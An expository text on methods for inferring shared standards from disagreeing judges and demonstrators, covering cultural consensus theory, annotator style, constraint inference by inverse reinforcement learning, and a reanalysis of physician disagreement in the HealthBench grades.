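Anthropologists have a similar problem when they ask people about the beliefs of a community, since they don't know the answers themselves. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed a method now known as cultural consensus theory. Unlike the anaesthetists' model, it begins by testing whether people's answers could have come from a single answer key. The correct answer is the one the culture gives, so someone who calls a disease contagious is right if the community believes it is, even if a doctor would disagree.

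The theory assumes that everyone shares one key, that informants answer independently, and that each informant has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question. The researchers call this chance, D, the informant's cultural competence. Informants who don't know an answer guess at random among the L available options. Two informants give the same answer if both know it, and otherwise match with probability 1/L, so:

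probability of a match = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

For true-or-false questions, doubling the share of questions two informants answer alike and subtracting 1 estimates D₁D₂, the product of their competences. Three informants form three pairs, and the three products are enough to work out each informant's competence.

Romney and colleagues tried this on a general knowledge quiz with 40 true-or-false questions, for which they had the real answers. One student, X, gave the same answer as Y on 27 questions and the same answer as Z on 25, while Y and Z matched on 34. The estimated products are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70. Multiplying the two that involve X and dividing by the third gives the square of X's competence:

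0.35 × 0.25 / 0.70 = 0.125

X therefore knew about 35% of the answers. The same calculation gives 99% for Y and 71% for Z. According to the real answer key, with an allowance for lucky guesses, the figures were 35%, 80% and 80%. When the researchers estimated competence from matches among all 41 students, their estimates correlated at 0.93 with the competences calculated from the key.

The students' pooled answers, weighted by competence, were right on 39 of the 40 questions. The exception was a statement that the star of *Spartacus* had the last name Burton. Most of the students thought this was true, so the method scored it as true. (The star was Kirk Douglas.)

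If there is a single key, every entry in the table of corrected matches should be the product of two competences, so one column of numbers should account for the whole table, apart from chance. Factor analysis finds the column that accounts for as much of the table as possible, then another that accounts for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. Each column's eigenvalue measures how much it accounts for. Romney and colleagues required the first eigenvalue to be several times the second, the remaining ones to be small, and every informant's number in the first column to be positive. Researchers now commonly use a ratio of at least 3 to 1 between the first two eigenvalues. In the quiz these were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about 5.

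In interviews in a Guatemalan town, the test found a shared answer key for one topic but not for another. When 24 people said which of 27 diseases were contagious, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%. Average competence was 0.82, and all 24 agreed about nine of the diseases. When 23 people said which diseases needed hot or cold medicines, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative competence estimates. The researchers then analysed the other 12 separately, in case they formed a separate culture, but found no single key among them either. They concluded that people in the town did not share a coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

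This would help an observer who wants to know whether a shared standard exists. If one does, the method needs few people. Romney and colleagues calculated that nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle at least 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence.

This confidence depends on the assumptions, and the eigenvalue test can't detect a mistake that most people share. The four invented anaesthetists who trained together always match, and the fifth matches them on 80 of 100 patients, which is 0.6 after correction. Competences of 1 for the four and 0.6 for the fifth reproduce the whole table exactly, so the group passes the test perfectly. A shared habit also passes as easily as a binding rule, so the test doesn't answer Hart's question about whether people treat departures as faults.

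### Groups with different keys

The usual threshold can also miss a real division. Suppose 20 raters answer true-or-false questions. One group of ten follows one answer key without error, the other ten follow a second key without error, and the two keys agree on three quarters of the questions. Raters in the same group always match, and raters in different groups match on 75% of questions, or 0.5 after correction. The first two eigenvalues are 15 and 5, so the data just pass the 3 to 1 test, even though the groups give opposite answers to a quarter of the questions. If the keys agreed on 90% of questions, the ratio would be 9 to 1.

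In this tidy example the third eigenvalue is zero, so a careful analyst would notice the second. Random errors in real data would make it less obvious, so analysts should compare the second eigenvalue with the third as well as with the first.

Later versions of the theory allow for several answer keys. Anders and Batchelder (2015), in *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case*, developed a model in which subgroups of informants have different consensus answers, so fitting it also sorts the informants into groups. Their model covers answers on ordered scales and measures response biases separately, because a rater who avoids the bottom of a scale may otherwise seem to hold different opinions. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, did the same for answers that can take any value. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective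 Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, argue that in subjects such as leadership, where consensus defines what is true, there can be several "ground truths" if subgroups hold incompatible views.

Such a model could separate the two groups of ten raters, but it would do the same if one group were misinformed. For example, students who had all learned film history from the same bad book would also appear as a subgroup with its own answer key.

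This approach helps less with individual style, because one person alone cannot form a consensus. Romney and colleagues warned that their original method works poorly when informants "know" incorrect answers, and that idiosyncratic views need other kinds of models.

### Annotators with stable habits

An error table is based on the assumption that a judge's tendencies last, and it records every departure from the estimated truth as an error. B's many grades of 3 therefore count as inaccuracy, but B may have drawn the line between 2 and 3 in a different place. Researchers who train language models increasingly explain disagreement among annotators, the people who label training data, in this second way. They use the term "human label variation" for disagreement that reflects real differences in interpretation.

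Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether such differences are consistent. They used two datasets in which the same four annotators had judged every item and explained each decision in writing. In one, annotators decided whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other, they scored how related two texts were on a scale from −5 to 5.

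On the implication task, pairs of annotators agreed moderately, with a kappa between 0.31 and 0.41. One annotator was the most likely to say that one statement neither implied nor contradicted the other, and another was the most likely to see a contradiction. One item asked whether "He's a bad lot" implies "He's a dishonest person." An annotator explained that bad people can be honest or dishonest. Someone who reads less strictly might accept the implication, and the instruction to judge what a statement implies does not obviously rule out either reading.

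The researchers first checked that the annotators' explanations differed in more than subject matter. They measured features such as length and the use of words like "may". They then shuffled the annotators' names among the four explanations of each item, and repeated this 5,000 times. In both datasets, the annotators differed from one another much more under their real names than under the shuffled ones.

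Next, they trained a program to guess which of the four annotators had written an explanation, using 250 items for training and 250 others for testing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Using a numerical summary of the item, label and explanation together, the program was right 41.9% of the time, and 56.5% after the researchers removed much of the content that came from the item itself. Averaging many explanations by the same person helped far more. In a version of the test that did this, accuracy rose from 57.3% for one explanation to 96.4% for groups of 50.

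Averaging over an annotator's explanations largely cancels the item effects, which vary from one explanation to the next, and leaves the annotator's habits. Some of those habits are only ways of writing, but the researchers could still identify the annotators almost perfectly after removing everything the style features they measured could predict. A rater's style can therefore be stable even when no single judgment reveals it.

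Chen and colleagues also trained small language models to imitate each annotator. They first fine-tuned each model on the annotator's own labels and explanations. They then trained it to prefer the annotator's explanation of an item over somebody else's explanation of the same item. On the implication task, both explanations supported the same label, and the researchers treated the other person's as a valid alternative. After fine-tuning, one model matched the annotator's labels 63.8% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the best prompting method. The preference training made groups of outputs slightly more recognisable but did not improve the match with labels, which was 62.7%.

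The study covers only eight sets of annotations, four for each task, all in English. Its main limitation for separating style from error is that mistakes can be consistent too, so an annotator who has misunderstood the instructions will be just as recognisable as one with a defensible reading of them.

Asking people the same questions again can help rule out guessing. Romney and colleagues describe work by the anthropologist James Boster, who asked Aguaruna informants to identify manioc plants. Those who agreed most with others also agreed most with themselves on a retest, as one would expect if the people who disagreed mostly didn't know the answers. A rater who disagrees with the group but gives the same answers weeks later is probably not guessing, and may have a different standard or a fixed misunderstanding. A written explanation can help show which.

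### Estimated truth in AI training labels

Developers can apply error tables to training labels with standard software. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene* documents one such tool, which uses the same two EM steps to combine workers' answers. Cleanlab's *Estimate Consensus and Annotator Quality for Data Labeled by Multiple Annotators* describes another, which trains a classifier on the items and combines its predictions with the annotators' labels. Cleanlab says this gives more accurate labels than majority voting or Dawid and Skene's method.

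A classifier can help when each item has only one or two labels, because it also uses the labels on similar items. But it can also learn a habit that most annotators share. If most annotators mark messages in a certain dialect as rude, the classifier will learn to predict "rude" from the dialect, and its predictions will seem to confirm the majority's labels. An annotator who sees nothing rude in the dialect will then disagree with both the majority and the classifier.

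Assuming a single answer key is reasonable when raters check facts, but much less so when they judge tone or tact. Liu and colleagues describe the feedback used to train reward models as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous, and say that modelling it requires latent-variable methods, a family that includes error tables and consensus keys. Developers can also model ratings as depending partly on raters' viewpoints, as the social network X does when it selects notes to attach to posts.

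Using a single answer key affects the raters as well as the labels. Suppose 12 raters follow one key and eight follow another, and the keys agree on three quarters of the items. A single-key model assigns near certainty to the larger group's answers on the disputed quarter and estimates that each of the other eight raters is 75% accurate. If the developer then drops every rater who scores below 80%, the next batch of labels will show almost complete agreement.

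## Demonstrators with different goals and the constraints they all obey

Error tables and consensus keys require judges who answer the same questions. Many demonstrators pursue their own goals, so an observer cannot simply compare their answers. One driver may want the quickest route across town and another the most scenic. Suppose neither ever drives through the park, although it would save the first driver ten minutes and give the second the best view in town. People with such different goals are unlikely to all give up something useful by coincidence, so a rule probably forbids driving through the park.

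Computer scientists turn this reasoning into algorithms with inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for its actions and learns to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of what someone did and infers a reward that would explain it.

Many different rewards can usually explain the same behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the most trivial example: if the reward is always zero, any behaviour is optimal. Researchers often deal with this ambiguity by using a maximum entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied to the problem in 2008. It assumes that people favour rewarding paths without always choosing the best one:

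probability of a path = e^(reward of the path) / Z

Z is the sum of e^reward over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If there are only two paths, the probability formula is the same as the one for preference comparisons. The analyst looks for the rewards that make the observed paths most probable.

Scobee and Sastry added hard constraints, states or actions that are forbidden whatever the goal. A driver's behaviour may be complicated to describe with rewards alone, but simple to describe as hurrying to a destination without leaving the road.

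### How much an avoided cell proves

Suppose a map is divided into cells, and a person under no constraint would cross a certain cell with probability p. Forbidding the cell removes every path that crosses it, which multiplies the normalizing constant Z by 1 − p. Each remaining path becomes more probable by a factor of 1/(1 − p). If n people have all avoided the cell, forbidding it raises the likelihood of the whole record by a factor of 1/(1 − p)ⁿ, where (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability that n unconstrained people would all have avoided the cell by chance.

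| Chance that an unconstrained person crosses the cell | Chance that ten such people all avoid it | Rise in log-likelihood per person if the cell is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.028 | 0.357 |
| 0.10 | 0.349 | 0.105 |
| 0.05 | 0.599 | 0.051 |
| 0.02 | 0.817 | 0.020 |

Ten unconstrained people would all avoid a given cell on a popular route less than 3% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation when ten demonstrators do. But they would all avoid an out-of-the-way cell 82% of the time, so avoiding one is almost no evidence of a constraint.

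Demonstrators with different goals help because they have reasons to go to different places. Suppose ten people are walking to the station and would each cross a certain courtyard with probability 0.3, while ten others are walking to the market and would each cross it with probability 0.02. The probability that all twenty avoid it by chance is 0.028 × 0.82, or about 0.023. Nearly all the evidence about the courtyard comes from the people going to the station, while those going to the market provide evidence about other places.

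Every figure in the last column is positive because forbidding a cell that nobody visited always improves the fit, even if the cell is irrelevant. A program that only maximised the likelihood would therefore forbid every unvisited cell, so the method needs a threshold.

### Multi-Objective Constraint Inference

Earlier methods mostly assumed that all demonstrators shared one goal and that the observer knew what it was. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, dropped both assumptions. Their method, MOCI, starts with a pile of unlabelled trajectories, which are records of the paths people took. The analyst chooses the number of types of demonstrator in advance. Each type has its own reward, a weighted sum of features such as how much grass or rock a path crosses, but all types obey the same set of forbidden cells,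 C:

probability of a path for type k = e^(reward of the path for type k) / Z(C, k)

This applies to paths that avoid every cell in C. Any other path has probability zero, and Z(C, k) is the sum over the allowed paths only. Since nobody knows which type produced which path, the log-likelihood averages over the types:

L = sum over paths of log [sum over types of (share of type k) × (probability of the path for type k)]

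To maximise L, Shah and colleagues use a version of the expectation-maximisation algorithm that Dawid and Skene applied to anaesthetists:

1. Start with no forbidden cells, equal shares and random reward weights.
2. Calculate the chance that each path came from each type. If the types are equally common, and a path has probability 0.04 for type A and 0.01 for type B, it counts as 80% A and 20% B.
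3. Update the shares and adjust each type's reward weights. For example, if type A's paths cross four grass cells on average but the current weights predict three, raise type A's weight on grass.
4. For every cell that nobody visited, calculate what L would be if the cell were forbidden. Forbid the cell that raises L the most, then search again.
5. Stop adding cells when the best remaining one, c, raises L too little: L(C with c added) − L(C) ≤ d, where d is the threshold.
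6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until L stops changing.

Step 4 is a greedy search, because it takes the best single cell each time without checking whether a different combination would have been better.

Shah and colleagues call the threshold arguably the most critical setting. If it is too high, the method misses real walls, and if it is too low, it marks harmless cells that people merely disliked. They recommend dividing L by the number of paths, so that one threshold suits datasets of any size. But the threshold then stays the same however much evidence there is. At a threshold of 0.05 per path, the method forbids an unvisited cell that 5% of unconstrained people would cross, even though twenty such people would all miss it 36% of the time. With twenty people and ten such harmless cells, the method will probably forbid three or four of them. Yet it would never forbid a cell that 2% of unconstrained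 people would cross, even if 1,000 people had all avoided it, which would happen by chance about twice in a billion times.

The test is also weaker than Shah and colleagues' description suggests. They write that the method forbids a cell only if doing so raises the likelihood for all types of demonstrator at once, but forbidding any unvisited cell does that, if only slightly. The method can therefore forbid a cell because one type strongly avoids it, even if the others had no reason to go there.

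### The gridworld experiment

Shah and colleagues tested MOCI in a gridworld, a simple simulated map. Each demonstrator started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. One type of demonstrator preferred to walk on grass and the other on rocks, and neither could enter water. The researchers generated ten trajectories for each type, shuffled all twenty and removed the labels.

On a 6 × 6 grid, MOCI marked the water cells as forbidden and recovered the two types' opposite preferences for grass and rocks. It also marked several dry cells that no demonstrator had visited. False constraints were more common with very few trajectories, and slightly more common on larger grids, where twenty trajectories covered less of the map.

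The researchers compared MOCI with two earlier methods on a 5 × 5 grid. The first, from McPherson, Stocking and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021), extends Scobee and Sastry's approach to settings where actions have uncertain results. The second, from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), represents the constraints with a neural network. MOCI's mean squared error was 0.027, against 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method and 0.36 for the neural network. If a forbidden cell counts as 1 and an allowed cell as 0, these errors correspond to misjudging less than one of the 25 cells for MOCI, about six for McPherson and colleagues' method, and nine for the neural network.

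Most of MOCI's advantage over the earlier methods must come from something other than separating people by their goals, perhaps from learning the rewards instead of taking them as given. Shah and colleagues also ran MOCI with only one type, so it had to explain everyone's behaviour with a single set of preferences. Over 50 repetitions, the average error was 0.0267 with one type and 0.0233 with two, and MOCI found 93.5% of the forbidden cells with one type and 95.5% with two. With two types, the model explained the paths significantly better but was only slightly better at finding constraints.

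The demonstrators' different goals still matter because they lead to paths that cover more of the map. Once those paths are pooled, knowing which demonstrator had which goal seems to add little, at least in a world this simple.

### Varied tasks and personal strategies

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) had already used demonstrations of varied tasks to avoid learning overly strict constraints. In its example, a friend in your kitchen should not break the plates, whether you asked for toast or clean dishes. Someone who only saw the friend make toast might conclude that using the sink was forbidden too.

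Kim and colleagues set up a game between two programs. The first looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward within the current constraint, and the second looks for a constraint that this behaviour violates more than the expert's does. They take turns until the first program's behaviour is about as safe as the expert's. With several tasks, the first program learns a separate behaviour for each, but a single constraint has to fit them all. Unlike MOCI, the method requires the reward for every task as input.

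The main experiment used a simulated walking robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls but was penalized for doing so, and the learning program had no access to the real maze. The experts, which were also programs, demonstrated ten tasks with different destinations. When the learner was trained on only one task, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate models and combining their outputs also failed. Training one model on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze. This is probably because each separate model classes the places its own expert didn't go as possibly off limits, while in the pooled data one visit by any expert is evidence that a place is safe.

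Recovering a constraint exactly would take far more variety. Kim and colleagues showed that in their general setting it requires as many distinct expert behaviours as there are combinations of state and action, which is 125 on a 5 × 5 grid with five possible moves. Every expert must also lose some reward because of the constraint. The researchers consider exact recovery unrealistic and prove a weaker result. If the tasks are a random sample of those the learner will face, and there are enough of them, the learner will be nearly as safe as the experts on average. It could still be unsafe on a rare task that takes it somewhere no expert went.

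Three years earlier, Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, had studied the opposite arrangement, in which everyone has the same task but goes about it differently. All tennis players want to win, but some rush to the net and others wait for their opponent's mistakes. The researchers split each demonstrator's reward into two parts:

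reward for strategy i = shared task reward + αᵢ × personal reward for strategy i

The number αᵢ sets how much the personal part counts. The behaviour alone doesn't determine the split between shared and personal rewards. Suppose one player values a shot at 11 points and another at 9. This could be a shared reward of 10 with personal additions of +1 and −1, or a shared reward of zero with personal rewards of 11 and 9. Chen and colleagues penalise large personal rewards, which favours the split with a shared reward of 10.

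They tested this on two simulated tasks. In the first, a cart balanced a pole using 20 different strategies, such as leaning it to one side. In the second, a one-legged robot moved forward by hopping or crawling. The shared reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true task reward for the pole and 0.943 for the robot. A standard method that assumed a single reward had correlations of 0.51 and 0.89, because it mixed some demonstrators' strategies into the goal.

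The penalty depends on the assumption that behavior common to all demonstrators matters, so that behavior goes into the shared reward even if it has nothing to do with the task. If every pole-balancer had leaned the pole to the left, the method would have treated leaning left as part of the goal.

### Later methods

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 methods for inferring constraints. Only four handle several demonstrators, and one of those allows different experts to obey different constraints. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) applies Kim and colleagues' multi-task method to safety filters, which correct a machine's commands before it gets into danger.

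Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, looked for shared limits in comparisons instead of demonstrations. Their simulated raters had different preferences but all penalised unsafe behaviour. If the penalty is large enough, every rater prefers any safe path to any unsafe one. For example, if paths have ten steps and personal tastes are worth between −1 and 1 point per step, two paths can differ by at most 20 points in taste, so a penalty above 20 always outweighs taste. A single reward model trained on enough of these comparisons will then rank all safe paths above all unsafe ones.

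Such a model also learns the majority's tastes. Lin and Brown therefore trained a program to imitate the different kinds of rater and to choose among their behaviours when it faced a new task. Across six simulated environments, it committed 97% to 98% fewer safety violations than a program that optimized only the task reward. It still earned over 90% as much task reward as a method that was given the true safety rule. Safety got worse when the researchers randomly flipped some of the raters' choices. In a small language test with one question and three categories of answer, the program avoided all the harmful responses.

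The latest method, from *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), needs no examples of unsafe behaviour. It first learns from safe demonstrations how a machine moves, then generates similar paths that would have earned more reward. It treats the fact that the experts did not take these paths as evidence of a constraint. Zhang, Chou and Chiu evaluated the method in simulation.

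### Tastes, walls and rules

All these methods can infer a rule where demonstrators only share a taste. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, for example, MOCI gave both types a negative weight on water and also marked the water as forbidden, although a strong enough dislike of water would explain the same paths without any constraint.

A taste and a ban lead to different behaviour when avoiding something requires a large sacrifice. Suppose walkers dislike a muddy lane by 3 points. If the lane is otherwise equal to the alternative, the maximum entropy formula predicts that they take it about 5% of the time. If a closed bridge makes the lane 6 points better than the alternative, before counting the mud, they take it about 95% of the time. A strict ban would keep them out in both cases. An observer should therefore look for occasions when avoiding something means giving up a lot, and give less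 weight to those when avoiding it is easy.

Raising the stakes doesn't help if people never consider the alternative. Drivers with different destinations may all avoid a useful shortcut on every kind of trip because they learned their way around from the same instructor, not because they think the shortcut is forbidden.

People may also avoid something because they cannot do it. Scobee and Sastry describe a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. Their method treats the legal limit and the mechanical one alike. In Shah and colleagues' gridworld, the demonstrators could not physically enter the water, so the experiment tested whether MOCI could find physical barriers. An observer can't apply Hart's test to such data, because nobody breaches the constraint and so there are no reactions to a breach.

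### Rules that some people break

A single violation can keep MOCI from learning a hard constraint. The formula gives any path through a forbidden cell a probability of zero, so MOCI considers only cells that nobody visited. If 999 people keep off the grass and one person walks across it, the method can't learn that the grass is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge the same limitation, and Shah and colleagues give the example of a speed limit that drivers generally respect but occasionally exceed.

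*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) replaces bans with penalties, called soft constraints. A driver taking someone to hospital may decide that arriving quickly is worth the penalty for speeding. If the known rewards predict that 30% of people will cross a cell, but only 2% do, the odds of crossing are 0.02 instead of 0.43. That is a factor of 21, which corresponds to a penalty of about 3 points, since e³ is about 20. A method that allowed only bans would learn nothing from these data, because some people still cross the cell.

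*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) instead allows actions that count against a constraint, as long as their total stays below a limit on average. This suits a pollution budget better than a rule that each person should follow every time.

Soft constraints make it harder to distinguish rules from tastes. In the formula, a 3-point penalty for crossing the grass has the same effect as a 3-point dislike of wet shoes. The 2% figure is also ambiguous in the same way as a pooled tally of preferences, because it could mean that everyone crosses one time in fifty or that 98% of people accept an absolute rule that the other 2% ignore.

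### Demonstrators who lack skill

People also avoid things they are bad at. Learner drivers may all keep away from a busy roundabout that would save them time, and an algorithm that assumes they are experts will probably infer that the roundabout is forbidden. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* mentions this risk. Its authors expect that flawed demonstrations would make their method infer different constraints, under which the flawed behaviour would look optimal.

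Overestimating people's skill also makes ordinary avoidance look more significant than it is. Suppose an observer thinks unconstrained drivers would use a road 30% of the time because it is the best route, but drivers often choose poorly and would use it only 10% of the time. After seeing ten drivers avoid the road, the observer thinks the evidence favours a ban by 35 to 1, but the correct ratio is about 3 to 1.

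Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, estimated people's goals and expertise together. They define expertise as the ability to choose actions that fit one's own goals, and measure it with a number called the temperature, which is higher for people with less expertise. A person with a temperature near zero always picks the best action, and one with a high temperature chooses almost at random. In simulations, joint estimation produced errors about 100 times smaller on average than when the observer made wrong assumptions about the person's preferences and expertise.

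Their formula has an identification problem, though, because doubling every reward and the temperature together leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. Unless the analyst fixes the scale of the rewards, a clumsy person who cares a lot about the task looks the same as a more skilful person who cares half as much. The pneumonia researchers separated skill from preference using patients who later came back ill, but a record of paths includes no such outcome.

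### Tests with people

Most of the evidence still comes from simulations in which programs, not people, provided the demonstrations. The researchers usually wrote the constraint themselves and made the demonstrators obey it, so they could check whether the inferred constraint was correct. But these simulations leave out the carelessness, rule-breaking and shared training that make human behaviour hard to interpret.

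There are a few exceptions. Scobee and Sastry recorded people walking through an empty space to learn which paths they preferred, then used their method to detect an obstacle from how people walked around it. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also tried their approach on data from real users.

Chen and colleagues recruited ten students to teach a robot arm to play table tennis by moving it by hand. The students demonstrated three strokes on both the forehand and the backhand. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and with its best stroke it returned 90% successfully. But the researchers told the students which stroke to use, showed them a video of it and gave the algorithm the labels. The differences between strokes therefore came from the researchers' instructions rather than personal style, and anything the videos taught for every stroke could have ended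 up in the shared reward.

Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Heterogeneous Learning from Demonstration*, used recordings of people playing the strategy game StarCraft II. They cite early research in which averaging the flights of pilots following the same plan gave worse results than copying a single pilot. In their own test, dividing the players into three groups and training a separate model for each made prediction errors 62% larger than training one model for everybody, probably because each model had less data. A shared model with a small set of numbers for each player's style and a memory of earlier play reduced errors by 13%. The study predicted players' actions but did not examine which actions they considered forbidden.

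None of these experiments with people tested whether an algorithm could recover a rule that the demonstrators held one another to. Shah and colleagues propose cancer treatment as a future application, because patients differ in how they weigh survival against side effects, while doctors follow common limits on toxicity. Medical records would be a harder test than a gridworld, because a drug combination that no doctor has prescribed may be dangerous, but it may also be new, expensive or unavailable at the hospitals in the data.

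### Constraints on written answers

A developer could in principle apply the same reasoning to people who write example answers for a chatbot. Nobody has written almost any of the possible answers, so forbidding individual answers would make no sense. The constraint would have to apply to a feature of answers, such as giving out a private person's home address. The developer should choose requests where that feature would be useful, such as a request for help finding an old friend, because leaving addresses out of recipes isn't evidence of a constraint.

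The difficult part is estimating how often the writers would include an address without a rule. A language model trained on human text could provide an estimate, but the people who wrote that text mostly followed the same rule, so the estimate may be too low. If the true rate is 30% and the model's estimate is 2%, the calculated probability that ten answers would all omit an address by chance is 82%, when the correct figure is less than 3%.

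## Physicians grading AI health answers and the sources of their disagreement

An algorithm that learns constraints from demonstrations has to infer rules that nobody has written down for it. The physicians who helped OpenAI build HealthBench, a test of how well language models answer health questions, wrote their rules down but still often disagreed about whether a particular answer had followed them.

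OpenAI released HealthBench, which contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the 262 physicians who worked on it came from 60 countries and covered 49 languages and 26 medical specialties. They wrote more than 48,000 criteria, each worth a certain number of points, for judging the models' answers.

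Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a version of the benchmark that other developers can run, gives the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of needles and whose doctor wants her to start insulin. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why people need insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to ask a health professional about doses. It loses 8 points for invented clinical information and 2 for being too technical. An answer that ignored her fear and was too technical, but did everything else right, would score (5 + 7 + 4 − 2)/22, or 64%.

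Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 consensus criteria apply to many. They cover critical behaviour such as directing people to emergency care, and *Evaluating AI Models for Healthcare with HealthBench* notes that multiple physicians validated them. They are the closest thing in the data to a shared norm, because physicians had to agree on what a good answer should do.

A language model normally does the grading. To check its accuracy, OpenAI also collected grades from physicians, who read a conversation and an answer and marked a consensus criterion as "met" or "not met". In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these grades from 186 physicians. The grades cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one conversation, one answer and one criterion. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed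 on 22.5% of cases. Disagreement ranged from 19% for criteria about hedging (how an answer expresses uncertainty) to 30% for criteria about asking the user for missing information.

### Kinds of noise

Borgohain and Mariathas describe their work as a "noise audit", a term from *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021) by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. In a noise audit, researchers measure how much judgments vary when they ought to be identical. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, summarize the book's two main equations:

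mean squared error = bias² + system noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Bias is the average error, and a group whose members agree perfectly can still have it. Measuring bias requires a correct answer, and HealthBench has only the physicians' opinions. The second equation adds the squares of level noise (differences in overall leniency) and pattern noise (differences in reactions to particular cases) because variances, unlike standard deviations, can be added.

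Kahneman and his co-authors divide pattern noise further into a stable part and occasion noise. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of stable pattern noise, in which a doctor refers every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, because he once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer. If the same doctor is running late and tells his last patient of the day that the pain is only a muscle strain, that is occasion noise.

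Stable pattern noise can also be individual style, such as one physician's settled view that an answer should mention the emergency number first. An observer trying to learn the shared norm would set this view aside, but it isn't a random error. Calling all of the variation "noise" assumes that nobody wants it.

### The published variance shares

Borgohain and Mariathas scored each grade as 1 for "met" or 0 for "not met" and fitted a mixed model, which combines an overall average with random effects:

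grade = average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

The physician effect is positive for lenient graders, and the criterion effect is positive for criteria that answers usually meet. Physicians accounted for 2.4% of the total variance (0.1807), criteria for 15.8%, and the residual, which is everything else, for 81.8%.

The small physician share means few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Its variance of 0.0043 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in how often a physician marks a criterion as met. Borgohain and Mariathas also identified seven physicians with unusual grading, but removing those physicians' grades lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

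They interpret the 2.4% as level noise and the whole residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise. But their model has no term for the case, so the residual also contains differences between cases that physicians agree about. Suppose one answer tells a man with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, and another tells him to lie down and rest. Two physicians both mark the emergency criterion as met for the first answer and not met for the second. They agree completely, but the difference between the two grades goes into the residual and is counted as noise, because the physicians and the criterion are the same for both answers.

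### An approximate correction

The published disagreement rate makes it possible to estimate how much of the residual is agreement. If two physicians grade the same case, the squared difference between their grades is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. The average squared difference is therefore the disagreement rate. It is also twice the variance of physicians' grades within a case, so:

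within-case variance = disagreement rate / 2 = 0.22 / 2 = 0.11

Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that 22% of pairs of physicians disagree. If the whole residual were noise, the within-case variance would be about 0.15 (0.0043 + 0.1477), and two physicians would disagree on about 30% of cases.

Subtracting 0.11 from the total variance leaves about 0.07 that physicians grading the same case share. The split is roughly as follows.

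| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between criteria | 0.029 | 16% |
| Other differences between cases that physicians agree about | 0.042 | 23% |
| Physicians' general leniency | 0.004 | 2% |
| Specific to the physician and the case, or to the occasion | 0.106 | 59% |

The criteria and cases together therefore account for about 39% of the variance, which is the part physicians share. This figure is approximate because it combines results from two separate models. A simpler check gives nearly the same answer. If two physicians each marked 77% of cases as met at random, they would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35%, of them. The actual disagreement rate is 22%, which is about 38% lower.

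The main result holds after the correction. The part specific to a physician and a case, or to the occasion, is still by far the largest, and general leniency is still tiny. But more than a quarter of what Borgohain and Mariathas count as noise is probably agreement about which answers are better.

The correction also resolves an apparent conflict with MedHELM, another evaluation of medical AI, where the intraclass correlation between clinicians was 0.43. Borgohain and Mariathas contrast that figure with their 2.4% and suggest that the met-or-not-met format may hide some of the variation. But an intraclass correlation between clinicians normally measures what their scores have in common, so the comparable HealthBench figure is the 39%, which is close to 0.43.

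The 16% for criteria may include some individual style, depending on whether the analysis was crossed or nested. A crossed analysis treats a criterion as the same item whoever applies it, while a nested analysis treats each physician's use of it as unrelated to any other's. *Variance Component Analysis*, a guide to the statistics package statsmodels, illustrates nesting with two schools that are both labelled "school 1" but belong to different districts.

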